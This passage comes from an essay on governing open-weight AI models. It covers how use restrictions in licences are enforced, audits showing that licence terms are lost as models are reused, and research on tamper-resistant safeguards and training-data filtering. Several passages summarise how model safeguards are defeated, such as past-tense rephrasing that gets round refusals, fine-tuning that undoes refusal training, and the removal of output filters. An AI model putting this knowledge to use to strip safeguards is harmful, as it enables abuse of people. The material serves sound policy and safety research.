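A contract claim works only against people who agreed to the contract, which is its main weakness. Users often re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found a page where anyone could use a Stable Diffusion model without seeing any terms. Someone who gets a model this way has made no promise to the developer. In the case of the portrait app, the customer may have accepted the app's terms, but the friend who posted the picture did not.

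A developer that finds a user who accepted the terms and broke them can sue for breach of contract, but damages usually cover only the developer's own loss. If a man uses Stability AI's model to make a humiliating picture of a colleague, for example, it is hard to say what the company has lost. The colleague has been harmed, but she is not a party to the contract. The company could ask a court to order the man to stop, which might help if he has not already sent the picture.

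### Laws against hacking and circumvention

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute, is less useful for enforcing use restrictions than it appears. It prohibits people from accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access they have, and companies used to invoke it against people who broke a website's terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), however, the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access do not break this law merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose.

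Someone who runs downloaded weights usually does so on their own computer. Some scholars have argued that a model's trained refusals are a barrier, and that a person who removes them gains unauthorised access to what they block. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch, because the developer has already handed over the whole model.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Openly published weights have no such measure. A model's refusals probably don't count as one, since users have got round them by rephrasing a request in the past tense, and the Copyright Office has said that bypassing them is not circumvention. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) reports that the court in a case the publisher Ziff Davis brought against OpenAI compared robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should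 leave alone, to a "keep off the grass" sign. Like the sign, a licence that accompanies a free download states a restriction but doesn't stop anyone from ignoring it.

Blizzard, by contrast, won a claim under this act. Its Warden program checked for bots before players connected to its servers and while they played. MDY altered Glider to escape detection, and the Ninth Circuit upheld MDY's liability for selling a tool that bypassed the check. The claim succeeded because nobody could play without connecting to Blizzard's servers, and the developer of an open-weight model has no similar point at which to check users.

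### Llama and the Chinese military

These difficulties combine in one reported breach, in which six Chinese researchers built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama (Pomfret and Pang, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Reuters, 1 November 2024). Some worked at institutions under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The team fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version on 100,000 records of military dialogue and called the result ChatBIT. It was meant to gather and process intelligence, and the researchers hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do or whether anyone had put it into service.

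Meta's terms ban use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company also played down the breach. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean". Meta told Fortune (2024) that the role of a single outdated model was "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in technology.

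It is not clear which agreement the researchers broke. Reuters names Llama 2 but gives the release date of the first Llama, and *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also mixes details of the two. The version matters because unofficial copies of the first Llama were circulating by March 2023, and if the researchers used one, they may never have accepted Meta's terms. Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted these copies, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests.

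Meta's strongest claim would have been for copyright infringement. The researchers copied and adapted the model as well as running it, so the military ban is more closely connected to Meta's exclusive rights than the bot ban was to Blizzard's. But Meta would have had to persuade a court that it owned a copyright in the weights. It would also have had to find a suitable court. US copyright law generally does not apply to copying done entirely abroad, and foreign governments have broad immunity in American courts. In China, Meta would have been asking state judges to restrain the army, which is the difficulty Stallman raised about licences that forbid torture.

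The other claims were even weaker. For breach of contract, Meta would have needed to prove that the researchers had agreed to its terms and that it had suffered a loss from the use of a model it gives away. The laws on hacking and circumvention would not have helped, because Meta had published Llama 2 for anyone to download and the first Llama was already circulating freely.

The consequences were political. The US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party took up the story, and Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited it as evidence that export controls were needed. Meta was promoting Llama for American national security work. It had not lifted its ban for China, but it could now less easily present the ban as an objection to military use in general.

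Cheung describes another case, in which researchers at AVIC, a Chinese state aerospace company, used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar. In a simulation, the model raised the score for their jamming strategy by about 25 to 31 per cent. Cheung calls the licence restrictions "paper tigers". That is fair for the Chinese army, but a foreign military is the kind of user a licence is least likely to stop, so it would be a mistake to judge every restriction by that example.

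### Whether weak enforcement is a bad thing

In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued to enforce a responsible-use term. They thought there were "perfect test cases", because people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney had sued the operators of websites that did this, but the models' makers had not. As of August 2026, no developer's suit over such a term had settled whether copyright protects model weights.

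Henderson and Lemley don't think cost fully explains AI companies' reluctance to enforce their terms in court, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world. They suggest that the companies have reason to fear both winning and losing. The companies train their models on material from websites whose terms may forbid it. A company that won would strengthen the terms that others could use against it, and one that lost might create a precedent that weakened everyone's terms, including its own.

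Henderson and Lemley are "of two minds" about whether it is bad that use restrictions may be hard to enforce. One reason to welcome it is that companies write the terms alone and often in their own interest. Several forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, though the companies trained their own models on other people's work. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce these terms long before they enforce any that protect the public.

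Restrictions can also frighten people trying to make models safer. The Llama 3.2 licence forbids users from bypassing safety measures, with no exception for good-faith researchers. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". Researchers were testing at the time whether such models reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company removed the warning after they complained. Some bans, such as a blanket ban on medical uses, would do harm if people obeyed them.

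If courts will not enforce use restrictions, developers lose one of their few tools for dealing with misuse of open-weight models. They also lose a way to forbid speech that the US government cannot ban, since the First Amendment protects most hate speech and a good deal of disinformation. Unenforceable terms may still have some effect. Henderson and Lemley cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, which found that people feel they should keep to a contract even if the law would not enforce it, and companies may comply to avoid a long lawsuit.

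Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses to ban. For sexual deepfakes, they are surely right. A statute can apply to someone who makes sexual deepfakes of a colleague whether or not he accepted a licence, and it can let the colleague sue him directly. But a statute would do little about ChatBIT, for many of the same reasons that Meta's licence did little.

Statutes that rely on licence terms may be weak if people need no licence to use a model's weights. California's AI Transparency Act requires large developers to put a hidden disclosure in generated content and to bind their licensees by contract to preserve it. A developer that learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure must revoke the licence within 96 hours. If the licensee never needed a licence, revoking it achieves little by itself. The act also orders the licensee to stop using the system, and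 this statutory duty applies whether or not the developer owns any rights in the weights.

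## What happens to restrictions when models are copied and built on

People may respect a use restriction that no court would enforce, but only if they know about it. Many never visit the page where the author published the model. They use a fine-tuned copy that somebody else uploaded, or a program that runs the model, and they learn about the restrictions only if everyone in between has passed them on.

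### How many projects adopted restrictions

Most of the counts come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, report about 40,000 projects with behavioural-use clauses by the end of 2023. The table combines their figures for RAIL licences with a later count from *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*.

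| Date | Models under RAIL licences | Share of models with a declared licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | roughly 78,000 | 12.1% |

The number of restricted models nearly doubled after January 2024, while their share halved. The size of the fall depends on which licences count as restricted. If Llama's licence is included, the share was about 26% in January 2024. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found a share of 19% in April 2025 using a similarly broad category.

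These figures probably greatly overstate how often people chose RAIL licences. Stable Diffusion made image generators the most common type of model under these licences, and each fine-tuned copy that kept the original's licence label added one to the count. The share therefore depends heavily on which models people like to fine-tune, and the popularity of permissively licensed models such as Qwen may explain much of the later fall. Measured by downloads, RAIL licences ranked only fourth in January 2024.

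Among the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, 61.4% had permissive licences and 21.2% had model cards that referred to a use policy, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. The 21.2% figure excludes Qwen, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it, so someone who downloads a Qwen model could easily miss it.

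Some developers now make people accept conditions before they can download a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that such "gated" models accounted for just over 3.6% of downloads. Models with permissive licences can also be gated. The Swiss Apertus models have the Apache 2.0 licence, but according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), their download page records each user's agreement to a use policy. It is doubtful whether that policy can take back rights the Apache licence grants, but users at least see it.

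### From model to application

In their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues collected information on 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets from Hugging Face. They chose the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for programs that named them. A program can name a model in a comment without using it, so they analysed the code to check that it loaded the model. That left about 136,000 projects. They scanned each project's files for licences and compared these with the model's licence.

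Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 35.5% broke licence compatibility rules. In 85% of these cases, an application with a permissive licence used a model with a machine learning licence, such as OpenRAIL or Llama. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with machine learning licences had such a licence themselves.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules used. The share of links that fail drops to 3.2% under rules from the European Commission's licensing tool and to 1.1% under rules from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues reply that the older rules were designed for ordinary software and overlook the duties in machine learning licences. That is a good reason to reject the low figures, but the audit is still better evidence of how often licence terms are missing than of how often developers break them. Jewitt and colleagues assume that an application must include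 the model's terms, which is reasonable if the application comes with the weights or offers the model over the internet. But many applications only name the model in a line of code, and the user's computer then downloads the weights from Hugging Face. A developer who never hands over the model may have no duty to pass on its licence.

A second audit, by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (July 2026), also covered datasets. *Don't Trust the Label* traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and sorted the licences into seven categories. When a model had a machine learning licence, the application kept that category in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, and had a permissive licence in 77.9%. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, the BigCode project's code-writing model, and had a known licence, 314 had dropped its licence category. BigCode had redrafted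 its licence to make it easier for companies to pass on, but that does not seem to have helped.

Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of chains. This is weak evidence of compliance, because about nine in ten of the licences that the 2025 audit found in GitHub projects were permissive. Developers who had never looked at the dataset's licence would have matched it nearly as often.

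The 4.2% figure also has weaknesses. An application counts once for every dataset behind its model, so a few models can dominate the results. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 lists 21 training datasets and appears in 1,656 applications, so it could produce up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. The audit also covers only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models whose uploaders declare their training data. The difference between 0.4% and 4.2% shows how much the result varies with the sample and the method of counting. Still, both figures are very low, and none of these weaknesses seems likely to hide a high survival rate.

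*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,180 GitHub projects and found at least one licence conflict in 52% of their chains. That figure is a poor measure of problems with use restrictions, because it includes missing licences and combinations of two permissive licences, MIT and Apache, that few developers would worry about. The follow-up is more informative, because the researchers reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned, and developers confirmed 11 and fixed eight of those. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI licences such as Llama 2's.

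### From one model to the next

Restrictions are more often kept when people fine-tune a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared 320,065 models with the ones they were derived from. The licence had changed in 15% of the pairs, and the changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive or copyleft ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires people to pass on its terms, but when a model derived from a Gemma-licensed one had a different licence, it was most often Apache or MIT.

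The 15% covers every kind of licence and includes changes that tightened the terms. People who fine-tune a permissively licensed model have little reason to change its label, so the rate for restricted models may well be higher. Even so, uploaders of fine-tuned models seem much more likely than application developers to keep the original label, perhaps because they are filling in the same form on the same website.

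Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action, but carelessness would explain the pattern about as well. The model cards of derived models were about half as long as those of the originals, and about 30% of derived models had cards labelled as automatically generated. Developers who let a program write the card may not have thought much about the licence either.

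An audit of permissive licences supports the simpler explanation. These licences mainly require users to pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) checked for both in supply chains where the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models, but from only 8% of the applications. Large organisations did no better than individuals. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, seven had both the text and the notice.

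Jewitt and colleagues then took the few models that had both and checked 2,104 links to applications. The application kept the model's copyright notice in 5.75% of them. Their search could miss text in unusually named files, but in a test it found 93.6% of what a full scan found, so missed files can't explain much of the gap. Application developers therefore drop a credit line about as often as they drop a ban on surveillance. A credit line doesn't restrict how anyone uses the model, so dislike of use restrictions can't be the main reason developers drop these terms.

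### A chain from dataset to application

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can find sentences with similar meanings. Jewitt and colleagues looked up the licences of its 21 training datasets. Three have share-alike terms, which require anyone who adapts the data to keep the same terms. Nine have no declared licence, so their creators keep all their rights.

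The model is labelled Apache 2.0, which mentions none of this. It is unsettled whether the datasets' terms bind a model trained on them, but a reader wouldn't know from the label that the question exists. The model's page also lacks the full text of the Apache licence.

Suppose a developer builds a search tool for a company's documents. The developer reads "Apache-2.0", adds one line of code that loads the model, and publishes the tool under the MIT licence, which is the only licence that people who download the tool see. To pass on the share-alike terms, the developer would have had to check 21 datasets. The developer also couldn't copy the Apache text from the model's page because it isn't there.

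With StarCoder, the information is lost one step later, when a developer publishes an application under the MIT licence and leaves out the restrictions stated on the model's page. A user could still trace the model's name back to that page if the application fetches StarCoder from Hugging Face, but may not know which model it is if the developer runs it on a server.

### Why the terms disappear

Hugging Face takes a model's licence from a label that the uploader writes at the top of the model card. The site doesn't warn anyone when the label conflicts with the licence of a dataset or of an earlier model.

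Software companies have long used scanners to catch such mistakes. Tools like FOSSology and Black Duck read the list of packages a program needs and warn about incompatible licences. But a model usually isn't on that list, because the program loads it by name from inside the code. Conventional scanners also have no rules for a ban on surveillance or medical advice.

Copyleft licences show that familiarity and good tools help a licence survive. In the July audit, they survived 39% of the steps from model to application, nearly ten times the rate for machine learning licences. Coincidence can't explain most of their survival, because only about 6% of the licences in the 2025 audit's GitHub projects were copyleft.

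Jewitt and colleagues also suspect that developers think an application's own licence overrides the model's. This is plausible, since developers are used to choosing the licences for their own programs, but the auditors examined files and didn't ask developers what they believed. The best evidence of confusion comes from Wang and colleagues, who read 592 online discussions about licences. Questions about what a licence meant or allowed made up 21.1% of the discussions about models, compared with 3.6% of those about ordinary software. Half of the licence discussions about models were still unresolved after two years.

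Better tools could correct many licence labels. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. It can't help when the conflict is between a model and its own sources, for example when the training data has a non-commercial licence but the model's label allows commercial use.

### Missing labels and forbidden uses

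The audits check whether developers include a model's licence, not whether they obey its restrictions on use. A harmless code editor built on StarCoder would fail if its developer forgot to mention the licence, while a program for spying on people would pass if it included the licence word for word.

There is evidence that people use open-weight models in ways their licences forbid. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, a use that Stable Diffusion's licence plainly bans. Henderson and Lemley write that people regularly violate AI companies' terms and that companies rarely do more than suspend accounts. Developers can't suspend people who run downloaded models, because those people don't need an account.

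This shows that forbidden uses happen, but not how common they are or whether licences make them rarer. To find out, researchers would need to compare how people use similar models with and without restrictions, but they can't see most of that use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the growing number of shared models makes it hard even to know how far they have spread.

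The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests looking at indirect signs, such as altered copies posted publicly and abuse of similar hosted models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes that companies that host models publish regular reports on downloads, queries or users. These reports would show which models matter most, but no one can tell from a download count whether a user is a film student or a harasser. People who know their use is forbidden also have good reason to run the model at home rather than use a hosted service, so the indirect signs probably miss some of the worst cases.

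### Tracking how people use a model

McDuff, Contractor and two colleagues argue in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* that better tracking is urgent. McDuff and Contractor both helped to develop RAIL licences. Part of their evidence comes from a website where developers can assemble their own licence from ten compulsory restrictions and fifteen optional ones. People used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. This shows some demand for writing restrictions but not whether anyone obeys them, so they want tools to track compliance.

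They accept that a code scanner can detect restricted software but not what people do with it. They suggest a public place to report violations, similar to the question-and-answer site Open Source Stack Exchange, as well as fingerprints that identify a model and watermarks that identify its output. These are possible components more than a design for a working system, and they would solve different problems.

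Fingerprints would mostly help with missing labels. A developer can train a model to output its name in response to a certain question, or hide a pattern in the weights. Researchers are also developing ways to tell whether one model is a fine-tuned copy of another. Such methods could expose a copy of StarCoder relabelled as MIT-licensed, even if the uploader never mentioned StarCoder.

A watermark could help trace the humiliating picture from the portrait app back to Stable Diffusion, if nobody had removed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that fairly simple processing can remove or forge watermarks. Even an intact watermark wouldn't show that the woman in the picture had not consented. She already knows she didn't consent, so a good complaints system might help her more than a better watermark, though she would first have to find out about the picture.

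The main objection to tracking is privacy. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate users and researchers. This risk is serious for any tool that reports from people's own computers. A hospital may run an open-weight model on its own machines so that patients' records never leave the building. To check whether the hospital was using the model for medical advice, the model's author would have to see what the staff asked it.

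The objection is much weaker against comparing public labels, tracing a picture that someone has already posted, or publishing download totals. A gate like the one for Apertus is also fairly mild, since it records who agreed to the policy but doesn't track what they do afterwards.

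## Safeguards built into code and model weights

Developers can build limits into the software itself. Unlike licences and tracking, these limits restrict what the software can do, and they apply even to people who have never seen the licence. For example, a face-swapping program could block nude images. Enforcing such a limit does not require going to court, but anyone who has the files can try to remove it.

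### Filters, watermarks and missing features

A content filter checks what goes into a program or what comes out of it. Stable Diffusion came with one that replaced a finished picture with a blank image if the picture seemed offensive. A watermark marks the program's output, visibly or in a hidden pattern, so that people can tell a machine made it. An author can also leave out a feature, as the face detection team did when it removed the parts that would have made face recognition easy.

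Difficulty can also work as a safeguard. Some members of the deepfake project told Widder and colleagues that there was less reason to worry because realistic videos took so much effort to make. But one participant said he worked on the software to make machine learning "as accessible as possible", which would remove this safeguard if the project succeeded.

None of these measures will stop a person who can edit the code. Filters and watermarks usually run as separate steps before or after the main program, which works just as well without them. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) mentions a tutorial that promised to show how to remove Stable Diffusion's filter in five seconds. Leaving a feature out works for a little longer, because someone has to write the missing code, but one person can do that for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model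 Risk Management* leaves output filters out of its list of safeguards specific to open-weight models because users can easily disable them. A watermark trained into the weights is harder to disable than one added by the surrounding code, but developers struggle to make such marks both durable and hard to notice.

The deepfake developers decided against a filter because users could remove it, but that alone doesn't make one worthless.

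### What a removable safeguard is worth

Morrow's sum of desire, conscience and effort also applies to safeguards. Let *v* be the sum for someone tempted to misuse the software, and *r* the time, money and skill they would need to remove the safeguard. They go ahead only if *v* is greater than *r*, so the safeguard stops people whose *v* is between 0 and *r* and has no effect on anyone else.

They may also have cheaper options than removing it themselves. If it costs *s* to find a copy that somebody else has altered, and *a* to switch to a rival program, then the safeguard costs them only the smallest of the three:

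effective cost = min(*r*, *s*, *a*)

Making a safeguard harder to remove therefore achieves nothing once *r* is higher than *s* or *a*.

In the earlier example, 1,000 people are tempted to make an abusive video, of whom 300 would put in two hours of work and 50 would put in 20. If the program has a filter that each person must remove alone, and this takes 20 hours, the filter stops 950 of them. If one of the remaining 50 then posts an altered copy that others can find and install in two hours, the filter stops only 700. If finding and installing the copy takes five minutes, the filter stops hardly anyone.

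Websites that host code and models can therefore make a weak safeguard much more effective by taking down altered copies. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers of obscure programs may have less of a problem, because perhaps nobody will bother to post an altered version.

A safeguard's value also depends on how much harm each remaining misuser can do. A filter that stops 950 of 1,000 people from making abusive videos does a great deal of good, even though the 50 most determined get past it. If those 1,000 people were trying to make biological weapons, the 50 who got past the safeguard would be the main worry, and stopping the other 950 would offer little reassurance.

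Safeguards also hinder innocent users. A nudity filter would get in the way of a film-maker whose actors had agreed to a nude scene. If the filter is clumsy enough, the film-maker will also want a copy without the filter, and more people will have a reason to make and share one.

### Making harmful fine-tuning expensive

Developers of language models usually train them to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, so there is no separate filter to delete, but further fine-tuning can undo it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the models complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score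 on a test of general knowledge, because a badly damaged model is of little use to an attacker. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so a company that adapts a model for an innocent purpose can weaken its refusals by accident.

Henderson and colleagues had proposed a way to make fine-tuning itself less useful to an attacker. They wanted a model that would be no better a starting point for a harmful task than an untrained one. They measured an attacker's gain from having the model, given *n* examples of the harmful task, as

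gain(*n*) = best score starting from the released model − best score starting from an untrained model

If the gain is zero or less, the attacker might as well not have downloaded the model.

Their method rehearses the attack during training:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the copy now does that task.
3. Adjust the original so that a copy fine-tuned in this way would do worse, while keeping the original good at a task the author wants.
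4. Repeat, in their case 50,000 times.

They tested it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The model was supposed to be able to identify each person's profession but not their gender. They replaced every pronoun with "they", because otherwise even an untrained model could learn to identify gender from ten examples. The simulated attacker had 50 attempts to find the best settings, and they repeated the search six times with different data. The protected model was about as bad at identifying gender as an untrained one, and it could still identify professions. An older method, which tries to erase information about gender without rehearsing an attack, made no apparent difference.

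The experiment showed that the idea could work, but on a model far too small to be dangerous. The method requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it. Henderson and colleagues did not test whether people could still fine-tune the model for a wide range of other useful tasks, which is much of the reason for publishing weights.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. They called the method TAR. It starts with an ordinary safeguard that suppresses dangerous knowledge, then runs 750 rounds of training against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. Training tries to minimise

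λ₁ × (failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (damage to ordinary abilities)

where the two weights, λ₁ and λ₂, set how much protection matters compared with usefulness. It mattered a good deal how they defined failure. When they simply tried to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, the model held out for the first few steps of an attack and then gave way. It resisted for the whole simulated attack when they trained it to stay as uncertain as possible about the dangerous subject.

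They then ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured the results with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on which guessing would score 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on biology. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with earlier safeguards were back above 60%. On the chemical and cyber questions, the TAR model stayed close to the score expected from guessing. But it also lost an average of 10.6 percentage points on other subjects, which could deter developers whose rivals publish models without that loss. TAR did much less to protect refusal training, as attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

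Hossain and colleagues later tested a TAR model released by its inventors. Its worst score for harmful answers was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but its score on general knowledge was about 0.18 instead of 0.45, partly because it failed to give answers in the requested format. They tested refusals, where TAR is weaker, so their findings don't refute the results on weapons knowledge. But the findings do fit a wider pattern described in *Open Technical Problems*, which reports that inventors often say their defences survive thousands of steps or examples of fine-tuning, while the best result in outside tests is several hundred steps.

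Defences of this kind may be more useful against low-effort attacks. Hossain and colleagues also tested a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned it, a defence called Booster cut the score for harmful answers from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Booster had almost no effect against a full-strength attack.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

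All these methods try to suppress material the model has already learned. A developer who trains a model from scratch can instead try to prevent it from learning that material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages. The first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, and lets more than 90% of documents through. The second uses a small language model to check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for most of the training they used only the first stage and discarded everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

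The models trained on filtered data had 6.9 billion parameters and did as well as an unfiltered one on subjects unrelated to biology. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the relevant biology, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also failed to restore the dangerous knowledge, though it quickly defeated another safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's processing of dangerous material.

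The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They answered well when O'Brien and colleagues placed a relevant scientific abstract before the question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of safeguards in the study stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Filtering also seems to work only for removing knowledge. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from almost any text. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent deepfakes. A face-swapping model needs the same skill for a consenting actor's face as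 for a classmate's, so there are no dangerous facts to leave out. A developer could train an image generator without any nude pictures, but people who wanted to restore the ability could easily find some to train it on.

### Results from 2026

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) showed that developers could filter training data more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. The experiments used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models were too small to learn much about weapons. The largest model trained on token-filtered data was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging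 for their use on very large ones.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further in November. They filtered out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of those documents in one step that made the model slightly worse at predicting the removed text. A model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical articles to match an unfiltered one. A model trained with the added steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only threefold on their smallest model, so this method also seems to improve with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

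That figure is much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two are not comparable. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer questions correctly. A model may learn a subject's style and vocabulary long before it learns the facts.

Developers of protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins, often leave out data on viruses as a safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that this made models worse at handling viral proteins, with almost no effect on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost ability, and the computing cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model in the study.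 The paper also estimates that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data.

| Test | Largest model (parameters) | Effort to undo the safeguard | Loss of useful ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | BERT-tiny | Not undone in searches of 50 attempts each | None on the one wanted task |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 8 billion | Withstood most attacks of about 500 steps | 10.6 points on other subjects |
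| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Substantial resistance up to 10,000 steps | None found outside biology |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Ten times as much as for a leading method applied after training | None noticeable on other subjects |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | $47 to $79 of computing | Almost none on non-viral proteins |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 20 times as much as for filtering alone | Slight in general, larger in biology |

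Filtering has raised *r* in the cost model from almost nothing to a much higher level, but the computing is still cheap. O'Brien and colleagues accept this and think data may be the real obstacle. Their fairly harmless collection of questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. It is reasonable to hope that data will be an obstacle for weapons, but a single leaked collection would lower the cost for everyone else.

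Larger models would cost more to restore, but even a hundred times the cost would be around $10,000, which many organisations could afford. It is also unclear how well filtering works in the large models that companies publish. *Open Technical Problems* cites a test in which it was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. gpt-oss was also the only frontier open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported trying harmful fine-tuning before release, so most developers of such models have published no evidence of how long their safeguards would last.

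### Whether leaving a safeguard out is a fault

Developers can't be at fault for leaving out a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, and they have a good excuse for rejecting one that badly damages the model. A nudity filter in a face-swapping program is a much easier case, because the technique is available and adding it might take a volunteer a few days. One member of the deepfake project pointed out that some companies that run face-swapping apps on their own servers already filter nude pictures.

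*Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls developers the "first line of defence" for open-weight models and treats investment in safeguards as part of the commitment to openness. Tamirisa and colleagues appeal to the legal idea of reasonable care, which requires precautions against foreseeable harm. There is also a moral argument, whatever a court would decide. If a program's main abuse is well known and an easy precaution would probably prevent some of it, the developer needs a reason for leaving the precaution out.

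Skilled people can remove a filter, but this is a poor reason to omit one, because unskilled people may not be able to. A free licence isn't a reason to omit one either, since it allows filters that users are free to remove. Some deepfake developers felt that forcing restrictions on users would "actively invade" the users' systems. This would be a fair complaint about a hidden program that reported users' activity, but it is a strange description of a filter that they can see and delete.

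The developers' worry about forks is more serious, because a filter could do more harm than good if it drove most users to a version with no rules or moderators. Users are likely to switch if the filter often blocks innocent work, but much less likely to if it blocks only nudity, since people who make parodies and film effects would rarely notice it. A developer could first test the filter on a few dozen ordinary users and count the complaints.

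Henderson and colleagues also warn that developers may trust a safeguard too much. A developer who adds a weak filter and then feels free to publish something more dangerous may leave people worse off than with no filter. The filter should count in favour of release only to the extent that tests show it works.

A developer's responsibility also depends on what she can do. A laboratory that trains a language model from scratch can filter its data for less than 1% of the training cost, so it would need a good reason not to try. A hobbyist who fine-tunes the finished model can't filter the original training data, but she can leave the model's safeguards in place. Someone who removes a filter and posts the altered copy does something worse than leaving one out, because she deliberately makes abuse easier for everyone else.

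A developer who leaves out a filter that would have been easy to add shares the blame for abuse by the casual users it would have stopped. Determined abusers would have removed the filter, so any blame she shares for their videos comes from having released the program at all.

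## Deciding what to release and to whom

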